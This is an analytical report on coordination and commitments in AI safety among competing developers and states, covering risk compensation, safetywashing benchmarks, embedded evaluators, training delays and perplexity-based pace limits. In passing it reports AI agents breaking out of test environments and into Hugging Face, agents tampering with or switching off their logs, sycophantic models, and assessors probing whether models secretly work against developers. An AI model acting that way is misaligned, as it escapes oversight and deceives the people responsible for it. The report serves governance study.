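*Welfare Implications of Safety-Performance Tradeoffs in AI Safety Research*, a 2022 working paper by Robert Trager and colleagues, examines the main objection to sharing. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which introduces an interactive version of the paper's model, opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers learn how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government. Several years later, the systems that companies deploy are as risky as before.

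The explanation is risk compensation, the tendency of people to take more risks when an activity becomes safer. With seat belts and bicycle helmets, this usually cancels only part of the benefit. Competing companies have an extra reason to take risks, because each can use the safety improvement to launch a more powerful system and overtake its rivals.

Suppose a company is deciding whether to let its new agent carry out long tasks or only short ones. As in the launch-week example, the company would bear $2 billion of the damage from an accident.

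| | Short tasks only | Long tasks too |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 million | $150 million |
| Chance of an accident before the safety method | 1% | 4% |
| Company's expected gain before | $80 million | $70 million |
| Chance of an accident after the safety method | 0.5% | 2% |
| Company's expected gain after | $90 million | $110 million |

At first the company allows only short tasks, and the chance of an accident is 1%. A new safety method then halves the danger of both short and long tasks, which makes long tasks more profitable than short ones. The company allows them, and the public's risk of an accident doubles to 2%, even though each kind of task is safer than before.

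A method that cut the danger by 90% would have helped, because the company would still have allowed long tasks but the chance of an accident would have been only 0.4%. With these numbers, the public is worse off if the method cuts the danger by about 17% to 75%, and better off if the cut is smaller or larger than that.

The example exaggerates the problem because the company has only two versions to choose from. With many versions, it would probably increase its risk in smaller steps. Modeling Cooperation note that total risk can rise in Trager's model, but only under restrictive assumptions, and they consider this highly unlikely in practice. The more realistic worry is losing some or all of the benefit.

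Sharing safety research reliably lowers risk when companies can't turn extra safety into extra performance. In the model, this happens at the performance boundary, where any further gain in performance is prohibitively expensive. Suppose long tasks would have earned the company $170 million instead of $150 million. The company would have allowed them from the start, with a 4% chance of an accident, and the new method would have cut that chance to 2%. Safety research may therefore help most when companies are reckless, because they are already taking all the risks that pay, while a fairly careful company has more room to become less careful. The model assumes that safer technology doesn't encourage researchers to push the boundary outwards. If it does, companies will trade some of the added safety for performance even at the boundary.

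Risk compensation among AI developers is hard to measure because nobody knows what they would have launched without a given safety method. OpenAI's second pause in 2026 may be an example. The security fixes that came before it resumed training probably made each week of training safer, but they also made it possible to continue.

Even a large increase in safety work may not make up for fast development. In an illustrative calculation, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe when three companies race at full speed. Requiring every company to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5% would lower that chance to 53.6%, while a common limit on the share each uses for capabilities research would instead lower it to 4.1%.

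Those figures depend heavily on the assumptions. One is that using five times as much computing power for safety makes safety knowledge grow only about 1.6 times as fast. But the reason for the difference is plausible. The rule would stretch the most dangerous period of development from 18 months to 69, and whatever researchers learned early would make every later model safer. Sharing safety research would also work better under such a rule, because companies could not use what they saved to go faster.

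### When safety research makes models more capable

Hendrycks and Mazeika use the term "capabilities externalities" for the side effects of safety research on what models can do. Their examples include training language models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop this method to make models follow users' wishes more closely. But users also prefer cleverer answers, so the same training produces a better product. OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, whose success in late 2022 did much to intensify the race.

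Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, defended the work in 2023. He argued that researchers needed to solve simple alignment problems before harder ones, and that the method had sped up AI only modestly. His argument is reasonable, but it suggests that researchers should estimate how much their work might speed up AI before they publish it.

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* recommends that researchers measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general abilities. Suppose one method halves the rate at which agents tamper with their logs and leaves their coding scores unchanged. Another reduces tampering by 60% but raises coding scores by ten points. A company could share the first method with a rival at little risk to its own position, but sharing the second would help the rival catch up. Hendrycks and Mazeika would ask researchers to show that a method improves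 the balance between safety and capability, ideally while leaving capability almost unchanged.

Some researchers object that they need more capable models to study long-term dangers. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected problems don't require such models, and that safety researchers can leave advancing capabilities to others. Their reply was easier to accept in 2022, but some safety research does need more capable models. For example, researchers could hardly have studied how agents break out of a test environment if their models were too weak to attempt it.

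Companies can also exploit the overlap between safety and capability by presenting an improvement in capability as an advance in safety, a practice called safetywashing. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how far common safety benchmarks allow this. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reasoning, and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation between models and gave each model a single capability score.

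Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by score on each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means that the rankings are identical, 0% that they are unrelated and −100% that one is the reverse of the other. They counted anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. In the selected results below, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

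| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives better answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
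| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get round its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general capability, so a company could improve its results on these simply by training a larger model. Some benchmarks correlated negatively with capability, meaning that more capable models flattered users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon.

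How closely a safety property correlates with capability can depend on how it is measured. Calibration is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. When measured by the Brier score, a common measure, it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a test of knowledge, but the correlation was 20.1% with a measure that removes the effect of accuracy. Ren and colleagues also criticise Google DeepMind for reporting a test of bias as a safety result when the test's designers had included it mainly as a check on ordinary question answering. They recommend that anyone who creates a safety benchmark publish its correlation with capability.

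A property such as truthfulness still matters even if it tends to improve with model size, but a high correlation suggests that safety researchers could spend their time on problems that larger models won't solve. A company can't use these correlations to judge whether a particular method is safe to share. More capable models tend to score higher on a benchmark, but a method that raises the same score might not make a model any more capable. To find out, researchers have to test the same model before and after applying the method, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend.

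Correlations may also change as models improve. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of tests for AI agents, found a correlation between capability and misalignment of −0.45 among 21 models (on a scale from −1 to 1) and 0.07 among 19 newer ones. Within the newer group, the correlation was 0.54 for the first six models and 0.01 for the next 13, so a few models can change the result a lot. Adding the newer models to the original 21 raised the correlation by about 0.27, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.25 to 0.78. There may therefore have been no real change, but developers shouldn't assume that a figure from 2024 still holds.

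Sharing capabilities research would not always make a race worse. In the model from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, companies that immediately publish every capability finding slow down to the pace they would choose if they decided together, because none of them can get ahead. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, so sharing a safety method that also improves capability is more likely to help a rival catch up than to remove its reason for racing.

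### What companies have shared

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models, and they published the results in August. Each company relaxed some of its models' external safeguards so that the other could run the tests. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were aligned at least as well as its own models overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with misuse. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in tests of whether models invent facts, while its own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes.

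Both companies published unflattering findings about their own products, and neither had to reveal how it trained its models. Each also learned which tests the other considered important. But the exercise could not have delayed a launch, because all the models were already on sale. Both companies had released newer ones by the time the results came out.

Wired reported in August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to Claude over an alleged breach of its terms. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety evaluations. Companies can apparently keep safety work separate from a commercial dispute, at least when the work is limited to models that anyone can pay to use.

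Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety, in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They exchange this information privately, which makes them more willing to be frank, but outsiders can't tell how often they share anything or whether they act on it. The agreement did not cover xAI or the Chinese developers.

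Researchers from several competing companies also wrote a joint paper in 2025 urging developers to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it.

Rivals could also learn from the incident reports that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, but some came too late to be of much use. One Anthropic incident happened around January but came to light only in September. If Anthropic had noticed it and warned other developers within a month, OpenAI would have had roughly five months to check its own test environments before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The warning could have been brief and left out how Anthropic had trained the model, since other developers only needed to know how the environment had failed.

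AI developers could copy aviation's system for reporting near-misses. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and other aviation staff, and it removes names before sharing the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, and people who promptly report an unintentional mistake can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. An AI version would need a similarly neutral organisation, because a company won't readily admit a security failure to rivals that could use it to win customers. Companies would also have to keep prices and launch dates out of these exchanges, or they might break competition law.

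### American and Chinese researchers

Sharing is harder between countries, because governments worry that a safety project will help a rival's military or its AI companies. Scientists have still kept up regular contact through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. At their Beijing meeting in March 2024, they proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. That red line would allow much of the automated research that companies were pursuing by 2026, provided a person approved it.

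The Singapore Consensus of May 2025 lists research priorities rather than prohibitions. It came out of an April meeting in Singapore of about 100 people, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities. They divided the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. They also identified areas of mutual interest, where competitors would benefit from sharing what they learn. The document doesn't commit anyone to fund the research or share results, which probably made it easier for people from rival countries to agree.

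*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall and colleagues, compares the risks of cooperating on different topics, including whether joint work could advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. It concludes that research on verification and on shared protocols may be suitable. Verification needs cooperation because neither country would trust a monitoring device that the other had designed alone. Shared protocols, such as agreed procedures for testing a model, can be useful without either side seeing the other's models. Joint tests of how well models can help with cyberattacks would be riskier, since the results could show a rival what is possible.

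There is a precedent from the Cold War. In the 1960s, American officials told their Soviet counterparts about permissive action links, coded locks that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A lock doesn't make a warhead more powerful, so the Americans gave away little. But a country that trusts its locks may keep more weapons ready to fire, which is another example of risk compensation.

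The side effects of shared safety research on capability matter more when one country is behind. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models races between states. In the model, a country that is behind and only moderately hostile to the leader doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If a joint safety project also narrowed the gap, it could lead that country to take a risk it would otherwise avoid. Because China's developers are behind, American officials have some reason to care which methods are shared with them.

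*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests a pact in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power peacefully and inspects them for signs of weapons work. The pact is self-enforcing because each side gains more from keeping it than from breaking it. When the rewards for leading are high, however, it prevents a race only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. An AI pact would also be hard to design, because the general methods for building useful AI are often the same ones that make it dangerous.

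### Safety and ethics researchers

Even researchers who want companies to be more careful don't always share their work with one another. Some of them are divided between AI safety, which as used here mainly means research on losing control of advanced systems and on other catastrophes, and AI ethics, which mainly means research on present harms such as discrimination and on who is accountable for them. Some ethics researchers argue that talk of extinction diverts money and attention from people AI already harms. Some engineers reply that calls for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model.

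Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the split between the two fields by looking at who writes papers together. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Only 9.5% of the papers contained keywords from both fields. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field.

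That figure overstates the split. By the same keyword count, 51% of those authors had done some work in both fields. Roytburg and Miller also stress that the connections depend on a few people, since the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest chains of co-authors between the fields. But that share was still 52.9% when they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this dependence comes from how researchers collaborate in general. Better evidence of separation is that 16.9% of pairs of authors, one from each field, can reach each other through at most five collaborations, compared with 21.5% under random labels.

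This division makes it easier for a company to satisfy one group and ignore the other. It could publish a fairness audit while cutting its tests for loss of control, or do the reverse, and still find experts to praise it. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) analysed 3,550 papers for *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* and found that both groups were concerned about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce and weak governance. They recommend joint work on these problems, which the groups can do without first settling their disagreements about values.

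Roytburg and Miller propose benchmarks that a model passes only if it both resists jailbreaks and treats different groups fairly. Ren and colleagues found in 2024 that neither property tended to improve much with general capability, which suggests that a company would have found it hard to pass such a test just by training a larger model.

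## Commitments that hold when rivals do not stop

A company that adopts a cheaper safety method benefits even if its rivals don't adopt it, but a company that waits alone loses customers to one that doesn't wait. In the launch-week example, the company would have delayed its model if it had been sure that its rival would delay too. Commitments can provide that assurance, but only if rivals have some reason to believe them.

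### Four kinds of commitment

A pledge is a promise without conditions or stated penalties, whereas a conditional commitment depends on what others do or on a stated event. An assurance contract takes effect only once enough parties have signed it. A commitment with penalties also specifies what a company loses if it breaks the commitment.

Suppose five developers are each willing to wait three weeks for a repair, provided that at least three others wait too. A developer that pledges to wait might end up waiting alone. Under an assurance contract that needs four signatures, signing early is safe, because the contract has no effect until three others join. But a developer might prefer to stay out and take the customers of the four that sign. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation but gives every developer a veto.

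An assurance contract is enough in a stag hunt, but it needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the launch-week company could win another $200 million of business by launching while its rival waited. It would also avoid the $20 million cost of the delay but face an expected accident loss of $40 million, so breaking its word would leave it $180 million better off. A penalty of just over $180 million would deter it if outsiders were certain to find out. If they noticed only half of all breaches, the penalty would have to be twice as large.

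A commitment also needs a clear trigger. A company that promises to delay any "dangerous" model must decide what counts as dangerous when it most wants to launch. It has much less to decide then if it names a test in advance and promises to delay any model that switches off its log in more than one in 1,000 long tasks.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its team working on far more capable AI was less clear. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported in August 2024 that Altman had reaffirmed the promise, but as at least 20% of computing power for safety measures in general. Outsiders can't tell which work counts as safety or how much computing power OpenAI has.

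### When a voluntary promise beats a rule

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares voluntary promises with no promises and with punishing everyone who takes risks. In its mathematical model, developers from a population of 100 race in pairs. Each developer either takes precautions, which costs 1 unit per round, or skips them and moves 1.5 times as fast. Each round, the pair share 4 units of market income in proportion to their speed. The first to finish about 100 steps wins a prize of 10,000 units, which they split if they tie. A developer that skipped precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it earned.

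The model's formulas give the following average gains per round for one developer.

| Chance of disaster after skipping precautions | Both take precautions | Both skip them | Skips them against a careful rival | Takes them against a careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 51 | 62 | 122 | 0.6 |
| 60% | 51 | 31 | 61 | 0.6 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 | 0.6 |

When the chance of disaster is 20%, both developers do best by skipping precautions, which Han and colleagues count as useful innovation. At 60%, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff of 51 if both take precautions and 31 if both skip them, but each gains by skipping them whatever the other does. At 90%, they are in a stag hunt, where each does best by matching the other, and caution usually spreads.

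When the prize is large, two competing developers are jointly better off being careful if the risk of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/s, where s is the speed of a developer that skips precautions relative to one that takes them. But developers copy whoever does well, and caution spreads reliably only when the risk exceeds 1 − 1/(3s). Above that level, caution is also the better choice against an opponent who is equally likely to be careful or careless. With s = 1.5, developers therefore take too many risks when the chance of disaster is between about 33% and 78%. A blanket rule against risk-taking would help in this range but do harm below it, and regulators may not know the true risk until it is too late to change course.

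Han and colleagues therefore let two developers promise each other, before the race, to take precautions. A developer that refuses to promise can be careful or careless. One that promises can cheat or keep its word, and if it keeps its word, it can also punish a partner that cheats. Punishment slows the cheat, but the punisher loses some speed too. Developers that punish cheats also skip precautions when racing anyone who refuses to promise, so a rival can't exploit their caution by refusing.

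In one set of simulations, punishment cut the punished developer's speed by 1 and the punisher's by only 0.3. When developers punished every risk-taker on these terms, they suppressed risk-taking even where it was beneficial in the model. When they punished only broken promises, developers who had broken no promise could still innovate where the risk was low, and precautions became common in the range where developers would otherwise take too many risks. When punishing slowed both sides equally, some promise-breakers survived, but promises still reduced unwanted risk-taking. The results were similar when an outside institution did the punishing.

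Voluntary promises look better in the model partly because a disaster there harms only the developer that took the risk, whereas most of the damage in the launch-week example would have fallen on others. If the model included harm to the public, skipping precautions would benefit everyone in far fewer cases, and the freedom to refuse a promise would look less attractive. Developers in the model also learn over many races, which isn't possible if one accident could be catastrophic. An AI company has no direct way to slow a rival that cheats, though a supplier of computing power might have one.

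### What happened to earlier promises

None of these four commitments set a penalty for breaking it.

| Commitment | Trigger | Who can check | How the race enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Charter, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to AGI | Mainly OpenAI | As the reason for the promise |
| Anthropic's scaling policy, 2023 | Tests find dangerous capabilities | Mainly Anthropic | First as an emergency exception, later as a condition |
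| OpenAI's safety framework, 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Partly outsiders | As a reason to relax safeguards |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None | Outside assessors | Through the lack of any limit on pace |

OpenAI worried in its Charter that the final stage of building AGI would become a race without time for safety, so it promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned and safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". But OpenAI judges both the odds and the other project's values, and it has an incentive to judge in its own favour. It does not appear to have acted on the promise, although Anthropic has caught up with OpenAI.

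Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, required stricter safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pause if those safeguards weren't ready. The first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its limits only in an extreme emergency, such as reckless development by a rogue state. By October 2024 the company had reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, arguing that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. In February 2026, Semafor reported, Anthropic dropped the pledge and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

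Anthropic can reasonably argue that pausing alone might only help a less careful company. Rivals may also find a promise easier to believe if keeping it wouldn't ruin the company that made it. But leads at the frontier are short, so a company that promises to pause only when it has a significant lead will rarely have to pause, and Anthropic itself decides what counts as significant.

Anthropic had already changed a smaller promise with little publicity. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released Claude Opus 4 at its third safety level without keeping its original promise to define the fourth in detail first. Anthropic replied that it had replaced that promise in an October 2024 revision. It didn't highlight the change in its main version history, but discussed it in a marked-up document linked from the same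 page.

OpenAI went further in April 2025. Its updated Preparedness Framework, the counterpart to Anthropic's policy, said the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Outsiders would at least learn about the change, but if every developer had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry.

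Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* lists them as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now SpaceXAI). OpenAI says it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord is voluntary, and none of its reported terms limits how fast companies develop AI. Trump had already rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

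California penalises some broken commitments. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that would lose $200 million by waiting three weeks could treat that penalty as a minor expense. Companies can also promise less in the document the law covers, and thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a framework for SB 53 in addition to its own scaling policy. A lawsuit might cost a company more than these penalties. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which the attorney general described as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

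### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's September essay included both a promise that Anthropic would keep regardless of what its rivals did and proposals that needed their cooperation. He was worried about the speed of AI development and what the Hugging Face break-in showed. He feared that in six to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents might take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought that spending an extra year or two on aligning today's models before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

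The plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives independent evaluators lasting access to its systems, much as if they were employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

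Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators immediately. Amodei considers them essential because they could check whether companies keep any later promise to slow down.

In November Amodei proposed legislation based on risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how quickly AI can build its successor, and pacing more generally. Companies would assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A regulator could block the release of a model that proved too dangerous. To pace development, the law would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

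Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi agrees on both points and supports independent audits, but worries that a company could meet the rules with a risk report that reveals little.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. The METR employees can't see customer data or legally privileged material, and generally can't see model architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly dispute the redactions without revealing what they cover.

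These terms were better than some observers had expected. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a non-profit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, still needs the company's approval to publish.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside the largest banks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic expects evaluators to have expertise, independence, enough access and freedom to publish. Evaluators can't own shares in the company, and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work. But bank examiners represent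 a regulator that can punish the bank, whereas METR was chosen by Anthropic and its main power is to publish.

Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, but their tasks are narrower. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the limits on the organisations' access.

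| Assessor | Main task | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers without safeguards noticing | OpenAI selects the staff it can interview |
| METR | Assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests | Can use only approved models, documents and researchers |
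| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish findings |

Apollo's six-person team will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. Under the terms thezvi describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal.

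Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She told NPR that talking with staff helps evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

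OpenAI's programme may satisfy the White House Accord, but it falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. An evaluator with a fixed list of questions can test a company's claims about its models but is less likely to discover a problem that nobody at the company has mentioned. Even so, the four-month assessment is much more thorough than the review of the Hugging Face break-in, in which outside researchers spent six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which often missed key details.

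### A six-week delay and a 14-day wait

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model from November to January and said it would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities work to safety, security and related teams, and more than 100 other employees are following, according to UA.News. Anthropic also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and began training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller experiments continued, so the company will recover some of the lost time.

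Outsiders never saw the original training schedule and can't see when training starts. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic had told investors in its October share prospectus about a delay of more than a month. The post still accepts that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Securities law may therefore give outsiders a better reason to believe in the delay than Amodei's essay does. But Anthropic also said in the prospectus that the call to pace the frontier didn't describe its own development or release timelines.

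Investors don't seem to have considered the delay expensive. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though index funds were also buying the stock.

Under a new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The company can still use its previous model for capabilities research, so it loses only what the newer model would have added in those two weeks. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A company that trained a new frontier model every 90 days would then have little or no time to use each one before the next arrived.

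The rule has a clear start and end, but the exemption is harder to check. A method that makes agents more reliable might count as safety research even if it also speeds up capabilities research. METR's team could examine how Anthropic classifies such work if it can see the records of what the new model does.

### Perplexity as a measure of pace

Companies that agree to limit their progress need a way to measure it. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Language models learn in pretraining to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one, and perplexity measures how uncertain those predictions are. A model choosing between ten equally likely tokens has a perplexity of 10, while one that always predicts the next token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*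 (2026), a Japanese report.

To calculate perplexity, researchers give a model text that wasn't in its training data and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. They take the natural logarithm of each probability, average the results and reverse the sign. This gives the log-perplexity, and raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity. If the model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to three tokens, its log-perplexity would be about 0.77 and its perplexity about 2.15.

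OpenAI published scores on its own internal code. The perplexities below assume that it also uses natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.3 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 |

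Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measures, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's method of monitoring a model's written reasoning. The proposal could become a conditional commitment with a measurable trigger, but PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki has not yet set a first limit or a date.

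A perplexity limit would account for more efficient training methods, which a limit on computing power misses, but not for most improvements made after pretraining. thezvi observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores, though GPT-5.2 came almost three years later and was far more capable. A company could therefore stay within the limit while continuing to improve its models' reasoning.

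Perplexity is also hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could compare its model with OpenAI's because it had OpenAI's test data and divided text into tokens the same way. If every company had the test data, one could train on it and get a misleadingly good score. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either, because some text is inherently unpredictable. As models approach that limit, smaller improvements in perplexity may produce larger gains in ability. Developers would therefore also need to test directly for dangerous abilities.

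By publishing the scores, OpenAI gave its rivals more information about its progress, which could intensify a close race but would also help companies check whether others were keeping to an agreement on pace. Microsoft published a score in response. Anthropic had not published one by late November, and thezvi suggests that securities law made disclosure risky before 14 December, when the quiet period after Anthropic's stock-market debut was due to end.

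### What researchers contribute

Researchers could make perplexity scores harder to manipulate. A university group or non-profit could keep the test text secret, run each company's model on it under the company's security rules, and publish the scores. Researchers can also write the tests that trigger a delay and agree beforehand on what counts as passing.

Embedded evaluation needs people who understand how companies train models but don't depend on those companies for money. Few such people exist, and they can often earn far more at the companies they would inspect. A professional society could help by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and assigning them to companies in rotation. Companies would no longer choose their own evaluators, but the evaluators would still need the companies' permission to get in.

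Publicising a company's breach can itself be a penalty. Han and colleagues suggest that damage to a company's reputation could serve as punishment, and in their model punishments do better when the punisher loses little by imposing them. An independent researcher who compares two versions of a safety policy and publishes the differences gives up much less than a rival company that slows down to retaliate. This work would be easier if companies kept every version of their commitments online and marked what had changed.

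### Would an agreement break competition law?

American law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition, and courts don't accept safety as an automatic excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose code of ethics banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would endanger the public, but the Court rejected this defence because it treated competition itself as unreasonable.

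Agreements to limit technical progress have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler to limit competition on cleaner emissions. Unlike those carmakers, which held back technology that protected the public, AI companies would be holding back technology that may endanger it. A court might accept that distinction, but relying on it would be a considerable risk.

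Amodei acknowledges that some useful coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. This difficulty applies much less to what companies have done so far, since each can delay its own model, give evaluators access and publish its perplexity without an agreement. A company takes more legal risk if it publicly offers to wait on the condition that a particular rival also waits, because a regulator might see the offer as an invitation to collude.

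Congress could solve much of the problem by requiring every developer to wait or by exempting a defined safety agreement from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act already lets the government sponsor some voluntary agreements and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. But the Trump administration would have to support such an agreement, and the president has rejected a slowdown.

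### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Opponents of pacing argue that if American companies slow down and Chinese ones don't, China will eventually take the lead. How much of their lead American companies would lose depends on how much they slow down and for how long.

If all frontier American developers waited six weeks, they would lose about a fifth of their average lead of seven months over Chinese developers. If they instead slowed permanently to three-quarters of their previous pace while Chinese developers kept advancing at the full previous pace, the lead would shrink by three months a year and disappear in 28 months. If they slowed to half the previous pace, it would disappear in 14 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers depend heavily on copying American models.

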